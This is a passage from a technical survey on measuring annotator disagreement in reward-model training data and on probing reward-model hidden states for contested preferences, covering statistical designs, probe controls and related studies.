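*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested reward models only on the "much better" labels because the "slightly better" ones had low consistency. This removes noise, but it may also remove mild preferences that people really hold.

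Repeated forced choices do not reveal α, since the second and fourth populations in the table have the same rates of changed answers. With a "no preference" button, α is the share of people who press it, and μ is the share who choose A minus the share who choose B. But the button does not measure τ, and nobody in the first two populations would press it. Developers need both repeated questions and the button to measure all three quantities.

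Saravanan and colleagues simulated how this could affect decisions. They used 360 pairs: for a third, the right response was to average away noise; for another third, to personalize; and for the rest, to ask people for more information. All three types had the same vote shares, so even 512 forced choices per pair could not distinguish them. Adding repeats identified the pairs that needed personalization, and adding the button identified those that needed more information. Only the two together reliably sorted all three types. The researchers generated these data from their own assumptions and trained no reward model, so the simulation checks the mathematics but does not show how real annotators behave.

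Measuring τ for an individual pair would take many judgments. If 64 people each judged the pair twice, the estimate could still be off by about 0.25 in either direction (a 95% confidence interval), even with μ known exactly. Estimating the average τ over many pairs takes far fewer judgments per pair. With 1,000 pairs, two answers from one person and one from another for each pair would give the average to within about 0.09.

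These three answers would also be enough to train a probe for persistent disagreement. The training target for each pair would be the product of the first person's two answers minus the product of their first answer and the other person's. Each target is −2, 0 or 2, which is very noisy, but its expected value is τ. A regression from hidden states to these targets could average out the noise over thousands of pairs.

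### When the assumptions fail

The repeat formula assumes that a person's two answers are independent apart from their lasting tendency, but annotators who remember their first answer may repeat it to appear consistent. Suppose a 70–30 split is pure noise, but people remember and repeat their first answer half of the time. They will change their answer in 21% of cases instead of 42%, and the formula will give τ = 0.42 even though the population has no lasting differences.

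When repeating a pair, it helps to wait longer and to change how the pair looks. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two responses were, then rated some pairs again after a substantial delay with the responses in reverse order. Reversing the order would be even more useful for preferences, because someone who always clicks on the left-hand response looks perfectly consistent if the order stays the same and perfectly inconsistent if it changes.

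A long delay also has a drawback, because people can sincerely change their minds in the meantime. The formula counts such changes as noise, so an estimate of τ covers only differences that last as long as the delay. With a delay of three days, for example, the estimate may include tastes that would change within a year.

Forced choices by annotators with no preference may not be fair coin tosses either. Annotators in a hurry, for example, may well use length as a shortcut. Suppose 20% of people prefer A, 20% prefer B and 60% have no preference. If those without a preference pick the longer response five times out of six, and A is longer, the vote will be 70–30 although people who care are evenly divided. In general, the votes give μ + cα instead of the average preference μ, where α is the share of people with no preference and c runs from −1 (they always choose B) to 1 (they always choose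 A). If c is unknown, the votes don't determine even the average preference.

A "no preference" button means annotators don't have to guess, but some press it more readily than others. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgments, some annotators never called a tie, while one called ties in 25.7% of comparisons. Those who called more ties also agreed less with the consensus, and the researchers take this as a sign that excessive ties hide real differences in quality. A measured α therefore partly reflects how readily annotators call ties. It also combines annotators who find two responses equally good with those who think the two cannot be compared, unless each judgment has its own button.

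Even an accurate τ does not show why people differ. Saravanan and colleagues acknowledge that it can reflect different values or stable differences in how people read the instructions.

We also can't tell from τ whether the same people lose out every time. Suppose half of the users like only responses A and B, and the other half like only C. Each response pleases half of the users, but a chatbot that answers one question with A and the next with B pleases the same half twice, while answering with B and then C would please everyone once. Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024) point out in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* that models with a separate reward distribution for each item lose this information, which they call persistent annotator identity. They do not consider this loss a problem for judging the risk of a single response, but it matters for fairness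 over a series of decisions.

Annotator identities can provide some evidence of persistent disagreement even if nobody judges a pair twice. If the people who choose the shorter answer in one pair also tend to choose the shorter answer in another, they probably differ from the other annotators in a lasting way. Finding no such correlation is only weak evidence against persistent disagreement, because the two pairs may involve different tastes. Few public datasets allow this test. According to Jha, HelpSteer2 comes without annotator identities, and in PRISM only one person rates each conversation.

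### Richer features and a single score

Pooling people who differ can also produce votes that no set of scores can match. Suppose three equally large groups rank three responses A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Each group is consistent, yet two thirds of all people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. To match these votes, A's score would have to be 0.69 above B's, B's 0.69 above C's, and C's 0.69 above A's. No scores can meet all three conditions, because the three differences would add up to 2.08 when they must add up to zero.

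Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, study how this problem depends on the features from which a reward model computes its score, such as the hidden state. They compare the model's loss with the loss of an ideal predictor that knows the true vote share for every pair. The difference splits exactly into two parts:

excess loss = embedding loss + agreement cost.

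The embedding loss comes from features that don't distinguish responses people judge differently, while the agreement cost comes from vote shares that a single score cannot explain, even with the features available.

In their version of the three-response example, a poor set of features cannot tell A from C. Two thirds of people prefer A to B and one third prefer C to B, so A and C, merged into one response, beat B exactly half of the time. Giving every response the same score fits this perfectly, and the agreement cost is zero. Richer features separate A from C and bring the embedding loss to zero, but they also expose the cycle, and the best solution is still to give all three the same score. The excess loss is about 0.057 per comparison in both cases, but it comes from the features in the first case and from the score in the second.

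Dong and colleagues found the same pattern in artificial data and in real data on jokes and sushi, with features from a standard sentence-embedding model. As they increased the number of dimensions, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose, and their sum was often lowest at an intermediate size. They also argue that training the features and the reward head together does not reliably find this minimum.

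The result is only a weak argument against rich features. A reward head that can compute any function of the features could ignore the additional ones, so with perfect training they would never raise the total loss. If the loss does rise, the cause must be limited data or limits on the reward head. The result more firmly supports the conclusion that summarizing a divided population in one number still loses information when the features improve, and much of what better features add may never reach the score.

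If we assume that each person follows the Bradley-Terry formula, a cycle in their pooled votes would be evidence that they have different preferences, even if no one judges the same pair twice. If they all shared the same underlying scores, their pooled votes could not form a cycle. This is compatible with the impossibility result, because Saravanan and colleagues assume nothing about how a person's answers to different pairs relate to each other. Testing for cycles requires many people to compare at least three responses to the same prompt, and people can differ a great deal without producing a cycle.

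### Probes trained on vote splits

These limits also apply to any probe trained on anonymous forced choices. If careless people with identical tastes had cast the same votes, the probe would have the same training labels, weights and AUROC. The probe alone therefore cannot distinguish differences in taste from carelessness. Larger models and more votes per pair would improve its predictions of vote splits, but it still could not make that distinction.

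Removing careless annotators first would help only if they formed a clear group. The position paper *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri et al., 2026) reports no such group in the PluriHarms data. Most annotators were more consistent than chance, but inconsistency varied smoothly from person to person. Any cutoff would leave some noise in the data and could remove people with unusual but sincere opinions.

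Researchers could instead train on the ordinary labels and collect repeats only for a small test set, which is the design Saravanan and colleagues have in mind. They might take 500 pairs that the probe flags as contested and 500 that it does not, and have two people judge each pair, with one of them judging it again later. They would then compare how often the two people disagree with how often the same person changes their answer. If the probe detects persistent disagreement, the gap between these two rates should be larger for the flagged pairs. If both rates are higher for the flagged pairs by the same amount, the probe has found label noise.

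## Why a hidden state can hold more than the score, and how to test it

Repeated judgments could show what kind of disagreement a probe detects, but only if the hidden state holds a signal of disagreement. A simple geometric argument shows that it could, though the way developers train reward models gives some reason to doubt that it does.

### A direction the reward head ignores

A simple reward model could have a hidden state with only two entries, the quality of a response and its contestedness (how much people differ about it). If the reward head is w = (1, 0), the score equals the quality. The mildly amusing joke might have the hidden state (1.2, 0.1) and the divisive one (1.2, 0.9). Both score 1.2, but a probe with weights (0, 1) outputs 0.1 for the first and 0.9 for the second. The probe's direction is orthogonal to w, so moving the hidden state along it doesn't change the score.

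The argument also holds when the hidden state has no separate entry for each property, which real networks rarely have. Suppose the first entry is quality plus contestedness and the second is quality minus contestedness. The two jokes then have the hidden states (1.3, 1.1) and (2.1, 0.3). With w = (½, ½), both still score 1.2, and a probe with the weights (½, −½) still recovers their contestedness, 0.1 and 0.9.

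*HARVE* (2026) describes a method that uses the same geometry. It collects pairs in which a reward model gives a higher score to a response that games the scoring than to a good one, averages the shift in hidden state from the good response to the gaming one, and edits w to make the score less sensitive to that direction. The edit doesn't change the hidden states, so they still contain the information that now has less effect on the score.

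Some evidence also suggests that the hidden states of a working reward model contain useful information that its scores lack. In *Representation-Aware Advantage Estimation*, Li, Fu and Guo (2026) sampled eight responses to each prompt during reinforcement learning and smoothed the scores by pulling those of similar responses towards each other. The trained policy did better on three benchmarks when they measured similarity by the distance between the reward model's hidden states, but about as well as with no smoothing when they used the difference in score. Matching the hidden states to the wrong responses made the policy worse. However, the benchmarks measure overall quality, so the extra information may be unrelated to disagreement.

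### Usable information

The text determines the hidden state, and the hidden state determines the score. By the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, such steps can't add information about anything else:

I(disagreement; score) ≤ I(disagreement; hidden state) ≤ I(disagreement; text).

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The score cannot contain more information about disagreement than the hidden state does, and the hidden state cannot contain more than the text does.

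Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, point out that if no two sentences produce the same internal vectors, the vectors contain exactly as much information as the sentences. The same reasoning applies to the score. If scores had unlimited precision and no two responses shared one, each score would identify its response, and a reader with unlimited knowledge could look up how people reacted to that response. By this measure, even the score would lose no information. The measure is less helpful than it looks, because no real detector could work this way.

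What matters in practice is how much a limited reader can extract. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, made this precise. Choose a family of predictors, such as all linear probes. Then

usable information = lowest average loss without the input − lowest average loss with it,

where the loss is −log of the probability that the predictor gives to the correct label. If half of all pairs are contested, the best prediction without any input is 50% every time, and the loss is 1 bit. If the best linear probe on the hidden states brings it down to 0.9 bits, the hidden states contain 0.1 bits of usable information for linear probes.

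Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase through computation. Xu and colleagues give the example of encrypted messages, which contain as much information as the plain text but are useless to someone who can't break the code. Similarly, a reward model might turn text that is hard for a linear probe to use into a hidden state that the probe can use easily.

Pimentel and colleagues argue that researchers should always use the strongest probe they can, since a weak one underestimates the information present. That follows if the aim is to estimate mutual information. But developers who want a warning signal that adds almost no computation have a reason to prefer a weak probe. If only a large network can extract the signal from the hidden state, they could just as well train that network on the text.

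### Could reward training erase the signal?

The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on differences between scores, so a network might discard information that does not improve them. An extreme version of this happens in classifiers. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020) shows that when training continues after a classifier stops making errors on its training data, the last-layer vectors of each class collapse to a single point. *Quantifying the Variability Collapse of Neural Networks* (2023) reports that this can destroy information that other tasks need. If a reward model collapsed in the same way, responses with equal scores would have equal hidden states, and no probe could tell the two jokes apart.

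World models, networks that learn how an environment behaves, offer a closer parallel. In *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions* (2026), the training target was one number computed from a four-dimensional quantity. A probe then explained 49% of the variance in that number but only 10% of the variance in the full quantity. When the target was all four dimensions, the variance explained in the full quantity rose to 77%.

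Reward models have two advantages here. They start from language models whose hidden states already contain a great deal, and they usually see their training data only once, so they stop long before the stage at which neural collapse appears. The mathematics of the loss is also reassuring up to a point. With a linear reward head and margin m, the gradient of the loss with respect to the chosen response's hidden state is

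−(1 − σ(m)) w,

and for the rejected response it is the same with the opposite sign. The loss therefore pushes hidden states only along w and exerts no direct pressure on orthogonal directions.

However, training changes weights that all directions in the hidden state share, so it can damage the other directions as a side effect. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024) reports that a randomly initialized reward head can distort the language model's features. Its remedy is to keep the original text-predicting head and train both heads together on a weighted sum of the reward loss and a text-generation loss.

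The labels probably matter too, because recognizing contested pairs lowers the loss only if training uses individual votes.

### Swapping the two responses

To find out whether the signal survives, researchers first have to choose what the probe receives. For a pair, the obvious input is h_A − h_B, because the margin is w · (h_A − h_B). For disagreement this input fails. If 40% of annotators dissent when A comes first, 40% dissent when B comes first (leaving aside people's habits of clicking left or right), so a detector should give the same output in both orders. But a linear function of the difference changes sign:

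v · (h_B − h_A) = −v · (h_A − h_B).

A linear probe outputs v · (h_A − h_B) + b, where b is a constant. Swapping A and B flips the sign of the first term, so the output is the same in both orders only if that term is zero, in which case the probe outputs b for every pair. If the term isn't zero and the test includes every pair in both orders, the outputs are symmetric around b for both contested and uncontested pairs, so the AUROC is exactly 0.5 for any v.

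The sign change is correct for preferences, because swapping the responses reverses the preference. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) calls this property anti-symmetry. It makes a linear probe on the difference well suited to predicting which response wins, but useless for predicting whether people will disagree.

A badly designed test can hide the problem. If a dataset always lists the majority's choice first, the order reveals the human verdict, and a probe on the difference can do better than chance. New pairs can't be ordered this way because nobody knows the majority's choice. Researchers can instead put the response with the higher score first, since the reward model provides the scores.

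Several other inputs don't depend on the order of the answers. The simplest is the sum h_A + h_B, which works when the subject itself divides people, whatever the two answers look like. It fails when people disagree because of a contrast between the answers. Suppose some people like short answers and others like long ones, and one entry of the hidden state is −1 for short answers and 1 for long ones. The sum is −2 for two short answers, 2 for two long ones and 0 for one of each. A linear probe on the sum can't single out the mixed pair, which is the contested one, because its value lies between the other two. The absolute difference is 2 for the mixed pair and 0 for the others, so a linear probe can easily separate them.

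Absolute or squared differences treat each entry separately, so they can't distinguish the differences (1, 1) and (1, −1), although one might reflect length and the other tone. Products of entries would distinguish them, but a hidden state with 4,096 entries has about 8.4 million such products, far more than the number of labeled pairs. A solution with fewer parameters is to learn a few directions, project the difference onto them and square the results.

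Another option is to predict a variance for each response from its own hidden state and add the two. If a network g reads both responses together, averaging g(A, B) and g(B, A) also removes the effect of order.

### What a probe has to beat

A high AUROC on held-out pairs can have many causes besides the one researchers hope for, and each of these controls rules out a different alternative.

| Control | What it rules out |
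|---|---|
| A detector that receives only the two scores | The probe repeats what the scores already show |
| A detector that receives only length and topic | The signal needs no reward model |
| A classifier trained directly on the text | The hidden state offers no advantage over the text |
| The same probe on the language model before reward training | Reward training gets credit for what pretraining supplied |
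| The same probe trained on random labels | The probe memorizes instead of generalizing |
| No prompt in both the training and the test set | The probe recognizes familiar prompts |

The detector in the first row should be able to learn any function of the scores. With Nemotron, for example, a probe with an AUROC of 0.58 would beat the small-margin rule (0.40) but not the same rule reversed (0.60), so it might add no information beyond the scores.

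Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, give an example of the same mistake. A model always gives option one a score of 0, and gives option two a score of −2 when option one is right and −1 when option two is right. It always picks option one, yet you can always tell the correct answer from its second score. A probe that succeeds where the model fails therefore doesn't prove that the scores lack the information. In a small test on a language model's errors, a decoder trained on the final hidden state did not detectably outperform one trained on the scores of the candidate answers.

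Comparing two AUROCs is not enough to control for score, length or topic. For example, length and the hidden state might each reach 0.65 alone but 0.72 together. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt et al., 2021) proposes training one probe on the baseline and another on the baseline plus the hidden state. The difference in performance shows what the hidden state adds. In the language model RoBERTa, ordinary comparisons suggested that part-of-speech information decays in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that only the information already available from the word itself decays.

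Length deserves particular care because verbosity was the most common cause of disagreement in Zhang and colleagues' data. A probe that detects length differences would detect a real cause of disagreement, but developers can measure those differences by counting words, without a reward model.

Comparing the reward model with the original language model shows where a signal comes from. If the original model's hidden states predict annotator disagreement as well as the reward model's do, the signal survived reward training. If they predict it better, training erased some of the signal, and if they predict it worse, training made the signal easier to read.

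Training a probe on random labels shows how much it can memorize. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) assigned each word a random part of speech and kept it fixed wherever the word occurred. A probe can learn this task only by memorizing each word's label. On real part-of-speech tagging, a linear probe was 97.2% accurate and a small neural network 97.3%. On the random task, the linear probe reached 71.2% and the network 92.8%. Because the network can memorize more, its high accuracy on the real task is weaker evidence about the hidden states than the linear probe's.

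One test is to train the probe on contested labels shuffled across all pairs. Its score on new pairs should then drop to about 0.5, so this test mainly catches overfitting and faulty code. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a more demanding control, shuffling labels only among hidden states from the same position in a text. Researchers could adapt this to disagreement by shuffling labels only among pairs on the same topic. A probe trained on these labels can still learn which topics divide people, so if the probe trained on the real labels does better, it must have learned something more specific than topic.

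Control tasks, which use random labels, do not isolate a probe's ability to memorize, because accuracy on them also depends on the hidden states. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that this accuracy dropped substantially when the hidden states came from a randomly initialized model.

### From 95% to 65%

*Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) shows how much such details matter. Kirin probed Ouro-2.6B-Thinking to predict which of two replies people preferred in HH-RLHF. Ouro is a language model, not a reward model, and runs its layers four times for each token. The paper's first version reported an accuracy of 95.2% for a small neural network and 84.5% for a linear probe. The third version, from November 2026, reports 64.7% and 61.5%.

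The neural network had mostly learned to favor whichever reply came first, and the original test always put the preferred reply first. It scored 94.9% in a rerun of that test, but 19.2% when the order was reversed. In about three quarters of the pairs, it chose the first reply in both orders. The corrected figure is the average of the two scores.

The linear probe's result came from leakage between the training and test data. Each pair appeared twice, once as h_chosen − h_rejected and once with the sign reversed, and one copy could end up in the training set while the other was in the test set. A linear probe that fits one copy also gets the other right. A probe for disagreement would have the same problem, because a detector that ignores order gives both copies the same output. Splitting by prompt prevents this, and it also prevents a probe from getting a vague test prompt right just because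 the same prompt was labeled as contested in training.

Leakage can also lower accuracy. In the first version, a probe that judged each reply alone had an accuracy of 21.75%, far below chance. Most test replies had a near-duplicate in the training data with the opposite label, so the probe tended to give them that wrong label. Kirin had taken the low accuracy as evidence that the model stores preferences as comparisons between replies.

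The second version corrected these errors but cut off the end of long conversations, the only place the two replies differ. As a result, 615 of the 8,000 test pairs became identical and counted as errors. A disagreement detector based on absolute differences would receive only zeros for such pairs and could learn that people never disagree about long conversations.

After all the corrections, the linear probe still clearly beat always picking the longer reply, which was right 51.8% of the time. A network that read the two replies together was right in 65.6% of pairs, barely better than the 64.9% for one that scored each reply separately. The gap could be larger for disagreement, since two answers that are uncontroversial on their own can still divide people who have to choose between them.

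### The highest AUROC a probe could reach

Even a perfect detector of disagreement will not reach an AUROC of 1 when the labels come from a few votes. If annotators in general would split 80–20 on a pair, a sample of four will be unanimous 41% of the time. The pair is then labeled uncontested, and a detector that correctly flags it as contested is penalized.

The effect on the AUROC depends on the mix of pairs. Suppose that half of all pairs have a true 80–20 split and the other half a 98–2 split, and that a pair is labeled contested if at least one of its four votes dissents. Then 59% of the divided pairs and 8% of the nearly unanimous ones would be labeled contested. A detector that ranked pairs by their true split would have an AUROC of only 0.79. With ten votes per pair, it would reach 0.86.

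With four votes per pair, a probe with an AUROC of 0.70 would have covered about 70% of the distance from guessing to the ceiling, even though that AUROC would look mediocre. Researchers don't know the true splits in real data, so they can only estimate the ceiling under assumptions like these. More votes on the test pairs would raise the ceiling and cost much less than more votes on every training pair.

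### Fuzzy labels and missing data

A probe that gives a pair a 50% chance of being contested may have been trained on many similar pairs, half of them contested, or on none. *Gaussian Process Probes (GPP) for Uncertainty-Aware Probing* (Wang, Ku and colleagues, 2023) presents a method to separate these cases. In the paper's example, about 60% of people say that an olive is a fruit, because the concept is fuzzy. Someone who has seen one olive in a martini glass and heard it called a "blicket" may also be 60% sure that an olive on a tree is a blicket, but that person needs more examples.

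An ordinary linear probe is a single set of weights. A Gaussian process probe is a probability distribution over many possible sets of weights, which narrows as labeled examples come in. For each hidden state it therefore gives a whole distribution for g, the probability that the label is positive. Examples with similar hidden states affect this distribution most. Wang and colleagues compute two quantities from it:

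- Alea is the average entropy of the label given g, or E[−g log g − (1 − g) log(1 − g)]. It is high when the label is fuzzy.
- Episteme is the negative entropy of the distribution of g. It is high when the probe has enough data to pin g down.

In a simplified version where every value of g is equally likely at the start, a probe with no relevant examples has an average g of 0.5, but g could still be near 0 or 1. After 50 contested and 50 uncontested pairs with nearly the same hidden state, the average is still 0.5, but g almost certainly lies between 0.4 and 0.6.

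To test the method, Wang and colleagues randomly changed some positive labels to negative in a dataset of simple images, so they knew the true probabilities. The Gaussian process probe tracked these probabilities much better than an ensemble of 100 linear probes trained on resampled data. When the true probability was 0.5, the ensemble gave extreme predictions once it had eight or more examples. All the tests used image models, so we don't yet know how well the method works on reward models.

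What alea measures about disagreement depends on the probe's training labels. If the labels are "contested" and "uncontested", alea is highest where half of the similar pairs are contested and low where all of them are contested. If the labels are individual votes for A or B, high alea means that the votes are split. But with h_A − h_B as the input, alea is highest where the probe's predicted preference is close to even, so the method largely becomes the small-margin rule with newly fitted weights.

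Episteme describes the probe's training data, not the reward model's. If the reward model trained on thousands of legal questions and the probe trained on none, episteme would be low for a legal answer that the reward model scores reliably.

### A readable signal need not affect the score

In the example with two entries, a probe reads contestedness perfectly while the score doesn't depend on it at all. Real networks also contain information that they do not use. *The Objective Decides* (2026) describes a model of physical dynamics from which a probe could recover a conserved quantity almost perfectly, although the model's predictions did not depend on it. The direction the probe used began to affect the predictions when the training objective rewarded conservation. Conversely, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that in image models that count objects, some internal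 vectors strongly affect the answer even though probes recover little from them.

With a linear reward head, the score can depend on contestedness even when w · v = 0, where w is the head's weight vector and v is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1. Moving the hidden state a distance d along v changes the score by d(w · v), so a value of zero shows only that movement along v leaves the score unchanged. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives an example. Suppose both entries of the hidden state contain contestedness, so h = (c, c). If the probe reads the first entry, with v = (1, 0), and the reward head reads the second, with w = (0, 1), then w · v = 0 but the score equals c.

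Deleting the probe's direction would not reveal this either, because the other copy remains. When Jiang deleted a probe's direction in small sequence models, a new probe trained on what was left recovered the original accuracy in nearly every run. A better test is to keep deleting directions until no linear probe does better than chance, and then compare the damage with that from deleting the same number of random directions. In two pretrained models, this removed 71% and 89% of the accuracy on the task, while random deletions removed less than 3%. The corresponding test for a reward model would be whether its scores change once linear probes can no longer detect contestedness.

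Such interventions matter even more for earlier layers. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) split the scores of two public reward models into contributions from each component, then swapped components' activations between the preferred and the rejected response to measure their actual effects. The rank correlation between contributions and effects averaged −0.26 for one model and −0.03 for the other, so the contributions did not indicate which components mattered.

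Developers can use a probe's output to flag contested responses whether or not the score depends on the same information. They need interventions to learn whether contestedness raises or lowers the scores.

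## What probes have found inside language models and reward models

No published study appears to have trained a probe on an ordinary, frozen reward model to predict whether annotators will disagree. The nearest studies probe language models or look for something else, such as which response people prefer or how harmful a response is. Wang and colleagues train a diffusion model, rather than a probe, to read a distribution of rewards from a frozen encoder. The evidence from probes is therefore indirect, showing what kinds of information hidden states retain and how often the output omits them.

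### Uncertainty in language models

A language model's uncertainty about the next word can also be epistemic or aleatoric. After "Vänern is the largest lake in", only one continuation is right, so any uncertainty is epistemic, meaning the model lacks knowledge. After "Vänern is", many continuations are equally good, so the uncertainty is aleatoric. Both cases can have the same entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens.

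Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, tested whether a model's hidden states show if its uncertainty comes from missing knowledge or from text that is inherently unpredictable. They took tokens on which LLaMA 7B had an entropy of 2 to 3 bits and checked whether a larger LLaMA model's entropy was near zero or about the same. A linear probe on the 7B model's hidden states predicted which was true, with an AUROC of 0.94 when the larger model had 30 billion parameters and 0.93 when it had 65 billion. Predictions based on the 7B model's entropy alone reached an AUROC of only 0.54.

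That baseline is low by design, because all the tokens had similar entropies. A study of disagreement could use the same design, comparing contested and uncontested pairs with equal margins so that a probe could not distinguish them by margin.

The probes were trained on Wikipedia articles but also worked on code, parliamentary debates and a question-and-answer forum, with AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.88. These results exclude tokens for which the larger model's confidence was moderate. Including those tokens lowered accuracy for the 65-billion-parameter comparison from about 85% to about 75%.

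*Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?* (Dakhmouche, Letellier and Gorji, 2025) is a later study with a simpler target, whether a model's answer to a multiple-choice question is correct. It used about 100,000 exam questions for training and 14,000 for testing. The table compares the AUROC of a linear probe on each model's hidden states with that of the probability the model gave to its own answer.

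| Model | Probability of the answer | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.650 | 0.829 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.743 | 0.769 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.791 | 0.795 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.809 | 0.811 |

The probes show that Qwen's hidden states are about as informative as Llama's, but Qwen's answer probabilities contain much less of that information. The study's main proposal, a more elaborate Bayesian method, improved on the plain probe by less than 0.001. Reward models' hidden states could also contain more information about disagreement than the margin does.

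*Claim Laundering* (2026) tested models that resemble reward models more closely, because they also turn a hidden state into a score. These models help software agents decide what to do next, and the study tested whether they detect that the agent's last step failed. On phone tasks, when the record claimed success, the models' own scores detected failure with an AUROC of 0.51 to 0.61, while linear probes reached 0.74 to 0.79. Over all phone tasks, a classifier trained on the text alone reached 0.59 and the probes 0.77 to 0.80. The network had evidently made failure easier to detect than it was from the text, and the scores left much of this information unused. But whether a button press worked is a matter of fact, and a hidden state could contain such facts without containing anything about how people's tastes differ.

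### Which response people prefer

Several studies have probed for preferences. In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) trained linear probes at every layer of Llama, Gemma and Qwen models to tell preferred responses from rejected ones. Accuracy peaked in the middle-to-late layers. It was about the same before and after preference training, though it fell slightly in Llama 3.2 and rose slightly in Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.

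Probe accuracy depended more on the dataset than on the model. It exceeded 75% on Nectar, a collection of ranked chatbot responses, but leveled off around 60% on HH-RLHF, close to the 61.5% that Kirin found with a different model. Galatolo and Beloucif point out that annotators agree on only about 63% of HH-RLHF pairs and treat this figure as the upper limit on a probe's accuracy.

The real ceiling is probably higher, because a typical annotator agrees with the majority more often than with another random annotator. If every pair had a 75–25 split, two annotators would agree 63% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²), but a probe that always predicted the majority's choice would match 75% of the labels. The ceiling would be as low as 63% only if annotators were unanimous on about a quarter of the pairs and evenly split on the rest. The agreement rate alone doesn't distinguish these cases, although a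 disagreement detector would have no differences to detect in the first, where all pairs are equally contested, and the largest possible differences in the second.

Galatolo and Beloucif also examined PRISM, whose annotators come from many countries. Preferred and rejected responses had clearly different average hidden states in the original language models, but this difference shrank or vanished after the standard instruction and preference training. Galatolo and Beloucif conclude that such training erases preferences unlike those it was based on. If so, it might also erase information about who would dissent. But that information could remain even when the averages are closer together, since a probe can use a small difference along a direction in which hidden states otherwise vary little.

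The way developers train a reward model also affects what a probe can read from it. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) compares three ways of training Llama reward models on labels from a weaker model. One method, ANCHOR, kept hidden states closer to those of the original language model. A linear probe predicted human preferences better with ANCHOR than with the simplest method, by 4.1 percentage points on the training dataset and 4.9 points on a dataset the probe wasn't trained on. This is the closest match to the missing experiment because it probes frozen reward models. But the labels record only which response won, and the paper acknowledges that the probe doesn't separate factors such as verbosity or refusals.

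*JudgeBreak*, a benchmark of 95 evaluation settings, compares probes with reward models. Probes on the hidden states of Qwen3-32B, a language model, chose the better text 78.1% of the time on average, compared with 70.1% for the best reward model or prompted judge. Choosing the right layer raised accuracy by 8 points on average, which is a reason to look for disagreement in the middle layers as well as in the hidden state that feeds the reward head.

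The largest gap was on creative writing judged by experts, where the probes reached 96% and the reward models 11% to 15%. But reversing the reward models' scores would shrink the gap from about 80 points to between 7 and 11.

Where annotators disagreed about quality, every method in *JudgeBreak* stayed near chance, at no more than 57% on PRISM and on judgments of creativity. The hidden states could still contain a lot of information about disagreement. When half of the annotators prefer each response, no method can reliably predict a single vote, but a probe trained to predict whether annotators will be split could still succeed.

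If such a probe succeeded on a reward model, the signal might come from the original language model. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) compared ten reward models and found that those built on Llama favored words related to agency, while those built on Gemma favored words related to communion, or warmth towards others. The difference persisted when the models were trained on the same preference data with the same procedure. A reward model's scores therefore depend on what the model learned before preference training, and the parts of the hidden state that the score doesn't use may depend on it even more.

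### Disagreement in the outputs of language models

If language models already represented human disagreement well, their answers might reflect it. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) asked models with 8 to 671 billion parameters what share of annotators would choose a given label. They converted each predicted share p into a predicted variance, p(1 − p), which is highest for an even split, and correlated it with the variance in the real annotations.

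On HelpSteer2, the best prompted model reached a correlation of 0.23. Two smaller models, ModernBERT and DeBERTa, reached only 0.003 and 0.020, although Ni and colleagues had trained them on human vote shares. The trained DeBERTa reached 0.55 on a hate speech dataset, so the training method can work.

A probe should have to beat text classifiers like these two models, and their failure on HelpSteer2 suggests that disagreement about helpfulness is hard to predict from text. Two problems make the near-zero values weaker evidence for this. Both models were also worse than most prompted models at predicting the majority's choice, so they may have learned little from this dataset. The small number of votes also lowers the correlation that any predictor can reach. For example, if half of the items have a true 80–20 split, half have a 98–2 split, and each item gets five votes, even the true variances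 would have a correlation of only about 0.60 with the variance of the votes.

Training models to reason made their predictions worse on items where a large minority of annotators disagreed with the majority. On these items, models trained on problems with verifiable answers beat ordinary chat models in only 18% of comparisons. In a sample of cases where the two kinds of model differed, the reasoning models' predictions mostly relied on the assumption that every annotator would apply the guidelines the same way.

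Results for emotion labels are similar. In *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had four language models each name the emotion in 2,000 Reddit comments 40 times. The entropy of a model's answers had a rank correlation of 0.20 to 0.24 with the entropy of the human labels. A much smaller model trained on the same kind of comments reached 0.47, so the comments contain information about disagreement that the larger models' answers don't reflect.

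Two other studies found more of a connection between model behavior and human disagreement. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports that rewording the prompt changes most models' answers substantially more often on texts that divide human coders. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) reports that human agreement about bias in news sentences rises with model confidence for two of three models, but only weakly and unevenly for the third.

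The outputs of language models contain a weak signal of human disagreement, and its strength depends on the model and the task. Hidden states may contain more information than outputs, as they did for Qwen's wrong answers, but none of these four studies examined them.

### Six qualities in MRMBench

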